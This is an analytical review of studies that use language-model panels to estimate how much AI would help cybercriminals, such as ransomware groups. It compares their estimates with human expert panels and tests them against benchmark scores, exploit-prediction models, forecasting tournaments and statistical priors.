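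Some of the steps also leave little room for disagreement. The baseline for encrypting the systems is 80 percent, so any estimate that assumes AI doesn't make success less likely has to fall between 80 and 100 percent. The steps that Murray and colleagues held constant have even higher baselines, so including them would presumably have made the agreement look even better.

A fairer comparison would subtract the baseline from both estimates at each step and capability level, and compare only the uplift. In the pilot, panel A's probability for Frog WAF is 72 percent and panel B's is 38 percent, a ratio of less than two. Subtracting the baseline leaves uplifts of 47 and 13 points, a ratio of more than three.

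Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with their own two machine panels and again found that the models' probability estimates tracked the human medians well. Three base models have now given similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. But I would not count them as three independent confirmations, because all three were tested against the same nine people and the same scenario, and language models learn from much of the same public writing.

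Their rerun also indicates how much the choice of model matters. When the same persona ran on GPT-5.1 and on Claude Opus 4.1, its first-round answers differed by 4.8 points on average. After the mediator's summary and a second round, the difference was still 4.4 points. If people and machines differed by about 4 points in the original study, that gap was no larger than the one between these two models.

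### Do the models side with the cautious experts?

The two studies' results seem to conflict. In the pilot's rerun, GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to those of the more pessimistic panel, and Claude Opus 4.1's were even more pessimistic. But Murray and colleagues report that their machine estimates resemble those of the more conservative experts. They say this confirms earlier experiments that their organization, SaferAI, described in a 2025 technical report.

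The studies use different base models and prompts. In the ransomware study, the prompt included a warning about overconfidence, a check against the baseline and a point about real-world friction, each of which could have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates.

No published comparison has separated these causes. A study could do so by running all three base models with both prompts on the pilot's five questions. Until then, it would be premature to conclude that language models are generally more or less cautious than experts. Whether a machine panel resembles panel A or panel B may depend on how its builders set it up.

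The way tasks are presented may also affect the estimates. In the pilot and its rerun, people and models received the tasks from easiest to hardest, and their estimates mostly rose. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given one task at a time and, for some risk factors, gave a harder task a lower estimate than an easier one, while the human experts' estimates rose more steadily. Part of the rise in the pilot's rerun may therefore come from the order of the questions, so a model's rising estimates do not necessarily show that it can identify what makes one task harder than another.

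### Could the models have memorized the answers?

The models used to rerun the pilot could not have drawn on its human estimates, because their training data ends before Murray and colleagues first posted the pilot on March 6, 2025. The cutoff is September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not have drawn on the human estimates in the ransomware study either, because Murray and colleagues published them together with Claude's own in December 2025.

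I find this reply convincing, but it answers a narrow objection. Cybench appeared in August 2024, so its tasks may have been in the models' training data. That data certainly included a great deal about computer security, and presumably many of the reports and arguments that shaped the experts' views. If the field overestimates how much a skilled AI would help criminals, a model trained on the field's writing could produce the same overestimate even if its training data included none of the experts' answers.

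In the pilot, the people and the models both used task descriptions that a language model had helped to write. Not every Cybench task came with a description, so Murray and colleagues produced new ones with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of the benchmark's creators reviewed them. A description that made a task sound more impressive than it was could have raised both the human and machine estimates.

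Mario Fritz co-authored both the ransomware study and Scalable Delphi, so the second is not an entirely independent check on the first. Lorenz and Fritz also ran their panels when the human results were already available. They spent about $530 on the runs they report and about $1,200 on the whole project, including preliminary and discarded runs. Such runs are normal in research, and I see no sign that they picked the runs that agreed best with the experts. Still, a stronger test would fix the prompts and models, then publish the machine estimates before convening the human panel.

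### What agreement can and cannot prove

Agreement would be more convincing if people and models reached similar numbers for similar reasons. To examine this, Lorenz and Fritz had another language model, GPT-5.5, check each of 1,862 written rationales from the ransomware study and its rerun for 11 patterns of reasoning, such as mentioning the baseline or naming a technical limit on what AI could do.

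The human experts named a technical limit in 25 percent of their rationales, Claude Opus 4.1 in 62 percent and GPT-5.1 in 80 percent. Some of this difference is probably due to length, since GPT-5.1's rationales were about three times as long as the human ones. The pilot's panels were divided over whether the benchmark task is relevant to the real attack. The experts and Claude Opus 4.1 each raised this question in about 17 percent of their rationales, and GPT-5.1 did so in 47 percent.

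These patterns explain very little of the variation in the estimates, however. Across all ten risk factors, Lorenz and Fritz tried to predict how much uplift an estimator would report. The panel and the question together explained 27 percent of the variation, and adding the 11 patterns raised this to 29 percent. Two estimators can both write that criminals face technical limits but disagree about how tight those limits are, so similar rationales add little evidence that the estimates are right.

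The comparisons show that the models are not answering at random, since they start from the baseline and generally give higher estimates for more capable AI. GPT-5.1 also comes close to panel A's estimates on most of the pilot's tasks. It would have been a reasonable substitute for that panel, at a tiny fraction of the effort, but a researcher who trusted panel B would have had to reject its answers.

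Agreement also weakens for more capable AI, which is what companies and regulators mainly want to know about. Lorenz and Fritz found that the models' estimates were close to the human medians when the AI was only slightly more capable than the baseline, but diverged as the AI improved. In the pilot, all four panels, human and machine, put the chance of success for the easiest task between about 27 and 34 percent. For the hardest task, their estimates ranged from 38 to 82 percent.

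Closer agreement on those hard cases still wouldn't show that a model's estimates are accurate, because a panel of experts can be wrong. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a laboratory trial in which only about 5 percent of novices with access to language models succeeded, while the median virologist had predicted 40 percent. A model that matched that prediction would also have been off by about 35 percentage points.

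## Why do counts and totals disagree more than probabilities?

A probability can't exceed 100 percent, but the risk formula sets no upper limit on the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the harm per success. People and machines disagree most about these quantities. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues found that machine estimates of them were up to 70 percent lower than human estimates, while estimates of probabilities differed by at most 15 percent. The gap was wider still for the increase in total risk, where the human panel's estimate could be more than ten times the machine panel's.

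The two totals for the best AI of October 2025 describe slightly different systems. The experts answered for five tasks per benchmark and the machine panel for ten, so Murray and colleagues had to match that AI to a suitable task on each panel's list. On BountyBench the two tasks were close in the difficulty ranking. On Cybench the human panel's task ranked 11th from the easiest and the machine panel's ranked 19th, so the human panel arrived at the larger increase in risk even though it rated a weaker AI on that benchmark. For an AI that solves everything, both panels answered for the same tasks, and the human increase was again much larger. The panels' written reasons are consistent with this gap. Murray and colleagues note in the companion paper that the machine panel was much more doubtful about what an AI that solves all of Cybench could do for criminals, because the benchmark consists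 only of contest puzzles.

### Quantities have no ceiling

Part of the contrast comes from the scale. A probability with a high baseline has little room to rise, while a count has much more. Suppose the baseline is 10 criminal groups, and people estimate 50 while a panel of language models estimates 15. The models' estimate is 70 percent lower than the human one, and their uplift of 5 groups is an eighth of the human uplift of 40.

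The ceiling also limits the probability of the whole attack. If AI raised the probability of all five estimated steps to 100 percent, the chance of a complete attack would rise from 6.4 percent to only about 59 percent, because the other steps would stay at their baseline values. This ninefold increase is the largest that any answers to the probability questions can produce. The machine panel's most likely values imply a chance of about 10 percent with the best AI of October 2025 and about 13 percent with an AI that solves every task.

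The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and only their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues think this partly reflects real uncertainty about what very capable AI could do, but they point out that the difference could also arise because probabilities cannot exceed 100%.

The baseline of 200 attempts per group shows how little constrains an estimate of a count. One of the rough calculations behind it assumes that an average attempt takes about five person-days and that six of a group's ten members attack full time, which allows six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halve this because a group of ten would struggle to manage so many, which gives about 150 a year.

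An AI that did most of the hands-on work might cut the five days to two, or to half a day, and the number of attempts would rise in proportion unless something else limited it. The human experts disagreed about what limits the number of attempts. Some argued that finding flaws and writing exploits takes most of a group's time, and that AI could do much of this work. Others doubted that criminals would want to attack so much more often, since more attacks attract more attention.

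### The same limits and very different numbers

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with two other base models, the disagreement about counts went in both directions. These are the panels' second-round medians for the highest capability level, with their products:

| Panel | Groups | Attempts per group | Attempts per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1 |
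| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 | 79 |

A product of medians is only illustrative, because the expert with the middle answer for groups may not have the middle answer for attempts. Suppose three experts estimate 30 groups with 200 attempts each, 20 with 800, and 90 with 400. The medians, 30 and 400, multiply to 12,000, but the experts' own totals are 6,000, 16,000 and 36,000, with a median of 16,000. An error of this size could explain the difference between GPT-5.1 and the human experts, but it could hardly explain the difference for Claude Opus 4.1, whose product is 13 times the human one.

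The two machine panels agreed on what holds attackers back. Every second-round rationale from both panels for these two questions at this level named limits other than technical skill, such as law enforcement, a saturated market and how many partners ransomware operators can take on. The panels disagreed about how far the numbers could rise before reaching those limits. GPT-5.1 described an AI that solves the whole benchmark as a "near-senior automated exploit assistant", and its first-round answers imply a ceiling of about 2.7 times the baseline number of groups. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote of the "democratisation of technical aspects", and its answers imply a ceiling of about 18 times the baseline.

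At the lowest capability level, the two panels almost agreed, with first-round averages of 12 and 17 groups, and 218 and 220 attempts. At the highest level, the first-round averages were already 27 and 176 groups, so the exchange of views between rounds did not cause the gap. The exchange could not have closed it either, because each panel read only a summary of answers from its own base model. The personas in the original machine panel, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, also disagreed more as the AI improved. They agreed that a weak AI would bring in few new groups, but for the strongest AI, their assessments in the ransomware study ranged from a modest increase to a fundamental change in who can attempt such attacks.

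The baseline assumes that about 200 ransomware groups of this size exist worldwide and that 10 of them carry out this kind of attack. One argument in the human workshop was that others among the 200 could switch to it, so the number of attackers could grow without new groups forming. For an answer like 175 groups to be right, nearly all of the others would have to switch, or many new groups would have to form.

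The implied ransom total is also hard to explain. At the baseline success rate, 157,500 attempts would lead to about 10,000 successful attacks and $1.7 billion in ransom payments, twice what Chainalysis reported for all ransomware in 2024. Yet the scenario covers only one kind of attack on one size of company. Claude Opus 4.1 could still be right, because the question concerns a much more capable AI than criminals had in 2024. But an estimate this high needs an explanation of where the attackers and the money would come from, which a list of obstacles doesn't provide.

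Some of the gap in dollar amounts came from the misread ransom question, where most machine panelists started from $165,000 instead of $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask for the average payment among victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6 percent of the human median at every capability level. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates also started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times the median at the highest level. The new wording removed the misunderstanding but not Claude's steep extrapolation, which also appears in its counts.

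### Small gaps multiply

Even when probabilities agree closely, the total can be off by a sizable amount because small errors compound when multiplied. In the ransomware model, the chance of a complete attack is the product of five of the six estimated probabilities. If each of the five were 6 percent too low in relative terms, that chance would be about 27 percent too low (0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73). The sixth probability, the chance that the victim pays, affects only the ransom.

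This happens only if the errors are in the same direction. If three of the six probabilities were 6 percent too high and three were 6 percent too low, the product would be off by only about 1 percent. A panel can therefore be wrong about many steps and still get a reasonable total, unless its estimates are all slightly low.

A tenfold gap needs much less than a 70 percent shortfall on every quantity. In an invented example, a machine panel's estimate is 70 percent below the human one for the number of groups, 40 percent below for attempts, 30 percent below for harm and 27 percent below for the chance of success:

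0.30 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.73 ≈ 0.09

The machine panel's yearly loss would be about one eleventh of the human panel's, although only one of the four answers looks wildly different.

### The range can matter more than the best guess

The expected loss in the simulation depends on the means of the distributions fitted to the answers rather than on the best guesses. For probabilities, the mean usually stays close to the best guess. A beta distribution with parameters α and β peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) and has a mean of α/(α + β). With α = 2.8 and β = 2.2, it peaks at 60 percent, has a mean of 56 percent and is about as wide as the baseline range for getting into the network. With α = 31 and β = 21, it is much narrower and still peaks at 60 percent, but its mean is only about four points higher.

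The range has a much larger effect on quantities, which use the PERT distribution with its mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. Here are three invented answers, with the ends of each range as a and b for simplicity:

| Answer | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 50 | 400 | 102 |
| Estimate with AI, narrow range | 40 | 55 | 80 | 57 |
| Estimate with AI, whole baseline moved up by 10 percent | 11 | 55 | 440 | 112 |

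The estimator with the narrow range gives a best guess 10 percent above the baseline, which implies that AI helps attackers. But the simulation shows a 44 percent fall because the narrow range leaves out the long upper tail.

The baseline range is wide because nobody knows how many attackers there are today, and an AI that changes little doesn't reduce that uncertainty. An estimator who expects a 10 percent rise should therefore raise both ends of the range by 10 percent, as in the last row. A narrower range would make sense if AI made attackers easier to count.

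The ransomware model's own baseline is skewed in this way. Its means are 13.5 groups and 229 attempts per group, or about 3,100 attempts a year, while its best guesses give 2,000. GPT-5.1's first-round averages of 12 groups and 218 attempts per group are both above the baseline best guesses. But if they came with symmetric ranges, they would give about 2,600 attempts a year, and the simulation would show AI reducing attempts by 15 percent.

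The ranges around estimates can also widen the gap between human and model totals. For the highest capability level, the human medians multiply to 12,000 attempts and GPT-5.1's to 8,370, a ratio of 1.4. If the human ranges were 10 to 200 groups and 150 to 2,000 attempts per group, while GPT-5.1's were 20 to 35 groups and 250 to 380 attempts per group, the human means would multiply to about 34,000 attempts and GPT-5.1's to about 8,500, a ratio of four.

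Those ranges are invented, but the human panel's distribution of total losses did have a long upper tail. Murray and colleagues found that at least three quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean.

### One expert can carry the total

The sampling method helps preserve such a tail. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose a cautious expert expects 20 groups with 250 attempts each, and a bold one expects 100 groups with 900 attempts each. Their totals are 5,000 and 90,000 attempts, which average 47,500. If the simulation picked the two values independently, it would sometimes combine 20 groups with 900 attempts or 100 groups with 250, and the average would fall to 34,500.

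Keeping each expert's answers together therefore lets a single expert with very high estimates strongly influence the mean. If eight experts' answers imply a loss of $300 million a year and the ninth's imply $10 billion, the mean is about $1.4 billion, and the ninth expert accounts for four fifths of it. The median would still be $300 million. Some of the tenfold gap between people and language models could come from one or two people, and comparing the medians of the two distributions would help show how much.

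The distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, but not how much losses vary from year to year. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates total risk where rare, extremely costly attacks cause much of the harm, and recommend modeling such attacks separately. Even the human total, which is much higher than the machine total, may therefore be too low.

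### Nine scenarios, two of them with falling risk

These effects matter beyond the ransomware comparison because the published results for all nine scenarios use machine estimates. In seven of them, the best AI of October 2025 raises the expected loss above the baseline. The increase is largest for invoice fraud by an amateur, where the estimators wrote that AI already helps criminals collect information about their targets and write personalized emails. An AI that solves every benchmark task raises the estimated risk further. In the scenario about sabotage of a large electric utility, for example, the estimators wrote that existing AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits but that an AI at the top of the benchmark probably could.

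Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between the attackers' skill and the size of the increase. They also compared how much each risk factor contributed, using the logarithm of each factor's increase so that the contributions add up. For example, if the number of groups triples and the attempts per group double, the logarithms are 1.10 and 0.69, so the number of groups accounts for 61 percent of the change. No factor dominated across the scenarios, but attempts per group never contributed the most. The estimators' reasons for this included the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

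In the other two scenarios, espionage against an arms maker and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of October 2025 lowers the expected loss. The estimators attribute this to friction from AI tools that make mistakes and mislead their users. For the attacks on large companies, they applied this argument to the size of the ransom. In the espionage scenario, they acknowledged that a leading state's best cyber unit could keep such friction small, but all four main factors still fell slightly. Small reductions also multiply, so if each of the four factors fell by 5 percent, the total would fall by 19 percent.

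Murray and colleagues believe that narrow ranges contributed to the fall. The estimators could see the baseline ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetric ones, which lowers the mean wherever the baseline has a long upper tail. To separate this effect from that of the estimators' best guesses, one could keep those guesses, restore the shape of the baseline ranges around them and rerun the simulation. Any remaining fall would come from the best guesses.

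There is also reason to doubt that friction alone would keep the risk below the baseline for long, since attackers would have to keep using a tool that makes them worse at their work. The risk model assumes that all attackers make full use of AI, and they might not notice every mistake it causes. But a top espionage unit would presumably notice that its operations were going badly and return to its old methods, which would bring the risk back to the baseline.

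Friction and narrow ranges may have made the seven increases too small, as well as the two falls too large. They also lowered individual risk factors in the scenarios about data theft, the sale of stolen passwords and attacks that overload a company's servers. The total still rose in those three because other factors increased by more, so these decreases appear only in the breakdown by factor.

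## Can machine estimates be checked against known answers?

Nobody can directly score a language model's estimate of an attack step, so researchers test the models on related questions with known answers. The models do well at estimating how an AI system scores on a security benchmark, the question Lorenz and Fritz chose. The models' results are more mixed on questions closer to a risk estimate, such as which software flaws attackers will exploit.

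Checking an estimate directly would require a record of attacks by groups like the one in the question, using an AI of exactly the stated ability. No such record exists, and a short one would leave the true success rate uncertain. If seven of ten attempts succeeded, any true rate between about 35 and 93 percent would fit the result.

Lorenz and Fritz look for ways the estimates could fail. A reliable estimator should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it is given relevant evidence and get worse when that evidence is removed. They reject an estimator that fails either test, but passing both does not prove that its estimates of attack steps are right. They count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

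### Predicting a hidden benchmark score

Lorenz and Fritz's main test uses published results from three security benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, AI systems write working demonstrations of 1,507 flaws in open-source software. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five personas to predict it. On Cybench, the panel was given the success rates of 19 AI systems, with short descriptions of most of them, and estimated the rate of the 20th. CyberGym has results for 23 systems. BountyBench has 10 systems, each with separate rates for detecting, exploiting and patching flaws, so the panel predicted one of 30 rates at a time.

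The table gives each panel's average error in percentage points, with the correlation between predicted and true scores in brackets:

| Base model | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 (0.97) | 4.5 (0.97) | 5.6 (0.91) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 (0.95) | 4.9 (0.98) | 4.9 (0.93) |
| GLM-5 | 6.3 (0.96) | 4.2 (0.97) | 5.0 (0.94) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 (0.96) | 4.0 (0.98) | 5.8 (0.92) |
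| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.3 (0.94) | 10.8 (0.74) | 6.0 (0.86) |
| Average of the other systems | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

All five models do much better than the simple rule in the last row. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, match the two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Llama-4 Maverick is clearly worse on Cybench. This may be because it is the only one of the five that doesn't reason at length before answering, but it differs from the others in many other ways.

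The correlations on BountyBench slightly overstate how well the panels predict scores. The systems detect about 3 percent of the flaws, exploit 44 percent and patch 58 percent, so a panel can get most scores roughly right just from knowing which of the three tasks a score is for. That knowledge alone gives a correlation of 0.79. Among scores for the same kind of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

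Lorenz and Fritz also checked calibration. They sorted the predictions into ten bins, from 0–10 percent up to 90–100 percent, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the average true rate:

calibration error = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |average prediction − average true rate|

For the frontier models, this was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. It is smaller than the average error because predictions that are too high cancel those that are too low in the same bin. On BountyBench and Cybench, where each score is based on only 40 tasks, a perfectly calibrated panel could show an error of this size by chance. On CyberGym, chance explains at most about 0.6 points, so the small errors of 2.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 2.2 for Claude Opus 4.1 are not due to chance alone.

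The largest error on CyberGym was at the top of the scale, where the panel had to predict the score of a system better than any it had seen. Analysts need the same kind of extrapolation when they ask about an AI that solves every task. The panelists' plausible ranges were also less reliable than their best guesses, containing the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

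### Had the models seen the scores before?

BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training cutoffs of both frontier models. Cybench is older, so some of its early results could have been in their training data. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this in two ways.

The researchers first asked the models to recall each system's Cybench score without seeing any other scores or descriptions. GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the main test. GPT-5.1's memory was therefore hardly more useful than predicting the average. They then looked only at systems whose scores were published after each model's training data ended. The average error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.1, but with only 11 and 8 systems left, respectively, these differences could easily be chance.

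These checks make it unlikely that the frontier models were repeating memorized scores. They don't cover GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which came out after all three benchmarks. Lorenz and Fritz use those two models only to show that the test doesn't require a frontier model.

### What happens without the names

For the evidence test, Lorenz and Fritz had the panel repeat its predictions with less information. In one version, the panel received only numbers, with labels such as "Model J" in place of names. In others, it also received either the benchmark description or the names of the AI systems, but not both.

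With numbers alone, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores was 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, it rose to 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from the names, and the benchmark description alone made hardly any difference.

The negative correlations are what one would expect from a panel with no useful information about the hidden score. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. On Cybench, the other 19 systems average 24.7 percent when the best score is hidden (Claude Opus 4.6, 93 percent) and 29.3 percent when the worst is hidden (Llama 3 70B, 5 percent). An estimator that always answers with the average of the visible scores would therefore give the best system the lowest prediction and the worst system the highest, and its predictions would have a correlation of exactly −1 with the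 true scores. Panels that guess near the middle will show a weaker version of the same effect.

The estimates depend on evidence, as they should, but the kind of evidence that helped suggests that the panels were mainly ranking AI systems. Knowing the order is enough to do very well on this test. Suppose an estimator knows where the hidden system ranks and answers with the midpoint between the scores just above and below it, or copies the nearest score if the system comes first or last. This rule requires no knowledge of software flaws. With the scores that Lorenz and Fritz list, it would be off by an average of 3.5 points on BountyBench, 2.3 on Cybench and 1.4 on CyberGym, which is better than any of the five models.

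The models have to work out the ranking themselves, and they sometimes get it wrong. One panelist reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than several Claude models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", and predicted that it would score about 30 percent on Cybench. Lorenz and Fritz call this estimate reasonable, but GPT-4o actually scored 12.5 percent, well below o3-mini's 22.5 percent.

Product names make the ranking easier. GPT-5.1's training data ends long before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, but the version number suggests an improvement on Claude 4.5 Opus, whose score of 82 percent was in the table. Some descriptions also hint at the result. For example, the description of Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions its "lower success" compared with the best systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

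A breakdown of the panels' Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, also shows how much ranking matters. Lower scores are better. Predicting the overall success rate every time would score 0.163. Telling the systems apart improves this by 0.040, and miscalibration costs 0.006:

0.163 − 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.129

Nearly all the task results behind this figure come from CyberGym, so it says little about the other two benchmarks.

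In the hidden-score test, the panel knows which AI system is meant and predicts its score. For an attack-step question in a risk model, the panel instead starts from a score and predicts how often criminals succeed using an AI that can reach it. That AI is hypothetical and unnamed, so the panel lacks the information that helped most in the test.

A benchmark description adds little in this test, because every system faces the same tasks and the other systems' scores already show how hard those tasks are. The test therefore doesn't show that the models ignore descriptions. It also doesn't cover the judgment that risk estimates depend on, which is what success at a benchmark task implies about a real attack.

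In a closer test, the panel would be told the hardest Cybench task that an AI system solved and would have to predict which other tasks the system solved. This would at least check whether the panel can infer one ability from another. An even closer test would be to hide the result of an uplift study and have the panel predict how much AI helped real people, as the virologists tried to do for the laboratory trial in biology.

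### Predicting which flaws attackers will exploit

Researchers can test a language model's estimates by asking it how likely real attackers are to exploit particular software flaws. Public databases list hundreds of thousands of flaws, and attackers exploit only a small share. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free statistical model, publishes daily estimates of the probability that each flaw will be exploited, so researchers can compare the language model's probabilities with those of an established method.

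The most direct comparison is Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task*, an undated web page from a company that sells a rival prediction model. The company gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 the public records of 50,000 flaws and asked for the probability that attackers would exploit each one in the next 30 days. Fixing the 10 percent of flaws with the highest probabilities would catch about 20 percent of the exploited ones with GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7, 35 percent with Gemini 2.5 and 80 percent with EPSS. Picking at random would catch 10 percent. The language models' probabilities were also too high overall and clustered on a few values.

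The company has an obvious interest in this result, and the models are old. The comparison also isn't quite even, because EPSS uses signals such as published attack code and security advisories, while the language models worked mainly from each flaw's public record. The gap might be smaller if the language models had the same evidence.

Academic studies are more favorable to language models, but their evidence is less direct. In *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and judged language models "competitive but not decisive" against EPSS. Few of the studies checked whether the stated probabilities were calibrated, and none ran a controlled comparison with human analysts' decisions. Results also varied with the period the vulnerabilities came from.

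*A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), one of the reviewed studies, examined that last problem. Three small, older models classified whether attackers were exploiting each of 384 software flaws, half from before the models' training data ends and half from after. Their answers were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect result. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.77 on the older flaws and 0.82 on the newer ones.

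Across all models, prompts and questions, the average rose from 0.39 on older flaws to 0.44 on newer ones, which could be chance. Still, models relying on memory should have done worse on the newer flaws. Al Haddad and colleagues suspect that outdated reports in the training data confused the models about older flaws. Attackers' interest does change over time. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Zerologon, a flaw that many datasets treated as low risk before attackers adopted it widely.

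However, this study asked the models for a label rather than a forecast. For some flaws, the prompt included an entry from the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so part of the answer was already in the prompt.

Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (2026), in *ThreatLens*, used a design that would avoid this. For each week from October 2021 to March 2026, they gathered the evidence public by then. The answers were the flaws that entered the government catalog in the following 30 days. They trained their ranking models on earlier weeks and tested them on later ones. The top 20 flaws in each week's ranking contained 80 percent of the future entries, more than three times EPSS's share. These models were trained for this one task, so the result doesn't show what a general-purpose model could do, but anyone could put the same weekly questions to a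 machine panel.

Even a very good result would cover only part of what an attack-step estimate requires. EPSS predicts whether anyone will exploit a flaw, while the ransomware model requires the share of one group's attempts that succeed and how that share changes with a better AI. A language model could correctly predict which flaws attackers will exploit and still give poor estimates of how much AI would help them.

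### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test probabilities about real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so models cannot have memorized the answers. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two main comparisons with people. ForecastBench compared AI systems with the combined answers of the public and of expert forecasters on 200 questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus combines the best AI systems from its earlier contests and compares them with about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions.

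Early AI systems did much worse than superforecasters. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The system was compared with a strong human benchmark, the median of about eight superforecasters per question. But the paper calls ForecastBench relatively easy and describes the search for information as arguably the system's most important part.

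This is an encouraging sign that language models can weigh evidence and state a sensible probability. It has limited relevance to estimating attack steps, because a forecasting system can search for recent news about the event in question. A machine estimator in a risk study works from a fixed briefing, and no news report describes what criminals achieved with a hypothetical AI. Forecasting the number of ransomware attacks next year would be closer to estimating a risk model's baseline values than to estimating the uplift.

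Tournaments also need many questions, because a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70 percent was right. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using short memos about invented cases, where the exact probability follows from how each case was constructed. A researcher can then compare the forecast directly with the true figure. But the memos follow fixed templates and describe artificial worlds, so a good score doesn't require any knowledge of attackers.

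*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses exact answers to test how far a model shifts its estimate when it receives new evidence. Models answering without a reasoning phase did not update accurately, even in simple settings where a formula gives the answer. In a risk study, the estimator has to adjust the baseline in response to a benchmark result, so such mistakes would directly distort the uplift. Models with a reasoning phase, such as GPT-5.1, may do better.

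### Estimates that go into statistical models

Statisticians sometimes need to estimate a quantity before they have much data, so they express their beliefs about it as a probability distribution called a prior. Language models can supply priors from general knowledge, giving a best value and a range much as they do in a risk study. Statisticians can then compare the prior with the data to see how good it was.

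The first results were poor. In *Had Enough of Experts?*, Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues asked several models in 2024 for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities. Many of the resulting priors conflicted with the weather records, though those for some larger cities were useful. In a separate comparison with psychologists, asking the models to play experts from different subfields did not noticeably change their answers. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that models could identify the direction of an association but were often too confident about its size.

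*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of such knowledge and found that priors from six frontier models were about as informative as five observations from the real data. If a type of attack succeeds 60 percent of the time, a success rate estimated from five attempts has a standard error of 22 percentage points, while the uplifts in the ransomware study were mostly below 10 points. A machine panel's estimates should be considerably better than an estimate from five attempts because the panel starts from a researched baseline, but the baseline contains no information about the uplift itself.

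Accuracy also depends heavily on the model. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data, so the models could not recall a published figure. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23 percent of the true value. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which supplied the machine estimates in the ransomware study, had a median error of 80 to 89 percent. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently improve accuracy. In a smaller trial, access to web search made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less accurate.

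These questions came without a baseline or a briefing, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors on attack steps are probably much smaller.

In the most thorough test, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) used priors from language models to predict outcomes such as house prices from only 20 examples. The model estimated how strongly each feature of a house affects its price. Zou and Liu compared the resulting predictions with those of standard methods that assume nothing about the direction of an effect. On New York home sales from May and June 2026, which no model could have memorized, the prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8 percent. The advantage disappeared with 100 examples. In a wider test on 18 other datasets, the priors clearly helped on six and clearly hurt on four.

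When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", the models gave priors centered at or near zero, which amounts to making no guess. Something similar happened when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems. But feature names describe what is being measured, so relying on them is closer to using the knowledge that a risk estimate needs.

The models' errors were also nearly identical from one answer to the next. They had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers and rewordings of the prompt, and 0.89 to 0.99 between models from Anthropic and Google. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. If K estimates have errors of similar size with correlation ρ, they contain as much information as this number of independent estimates:

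K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent estimates. At that correlation, a panel of five personas on one base model would be barely more informative than a single answer. Zou and Liu did not use personas, and the correlation may be lower for attack steps, but nobody has measured it there because that requires the true values.

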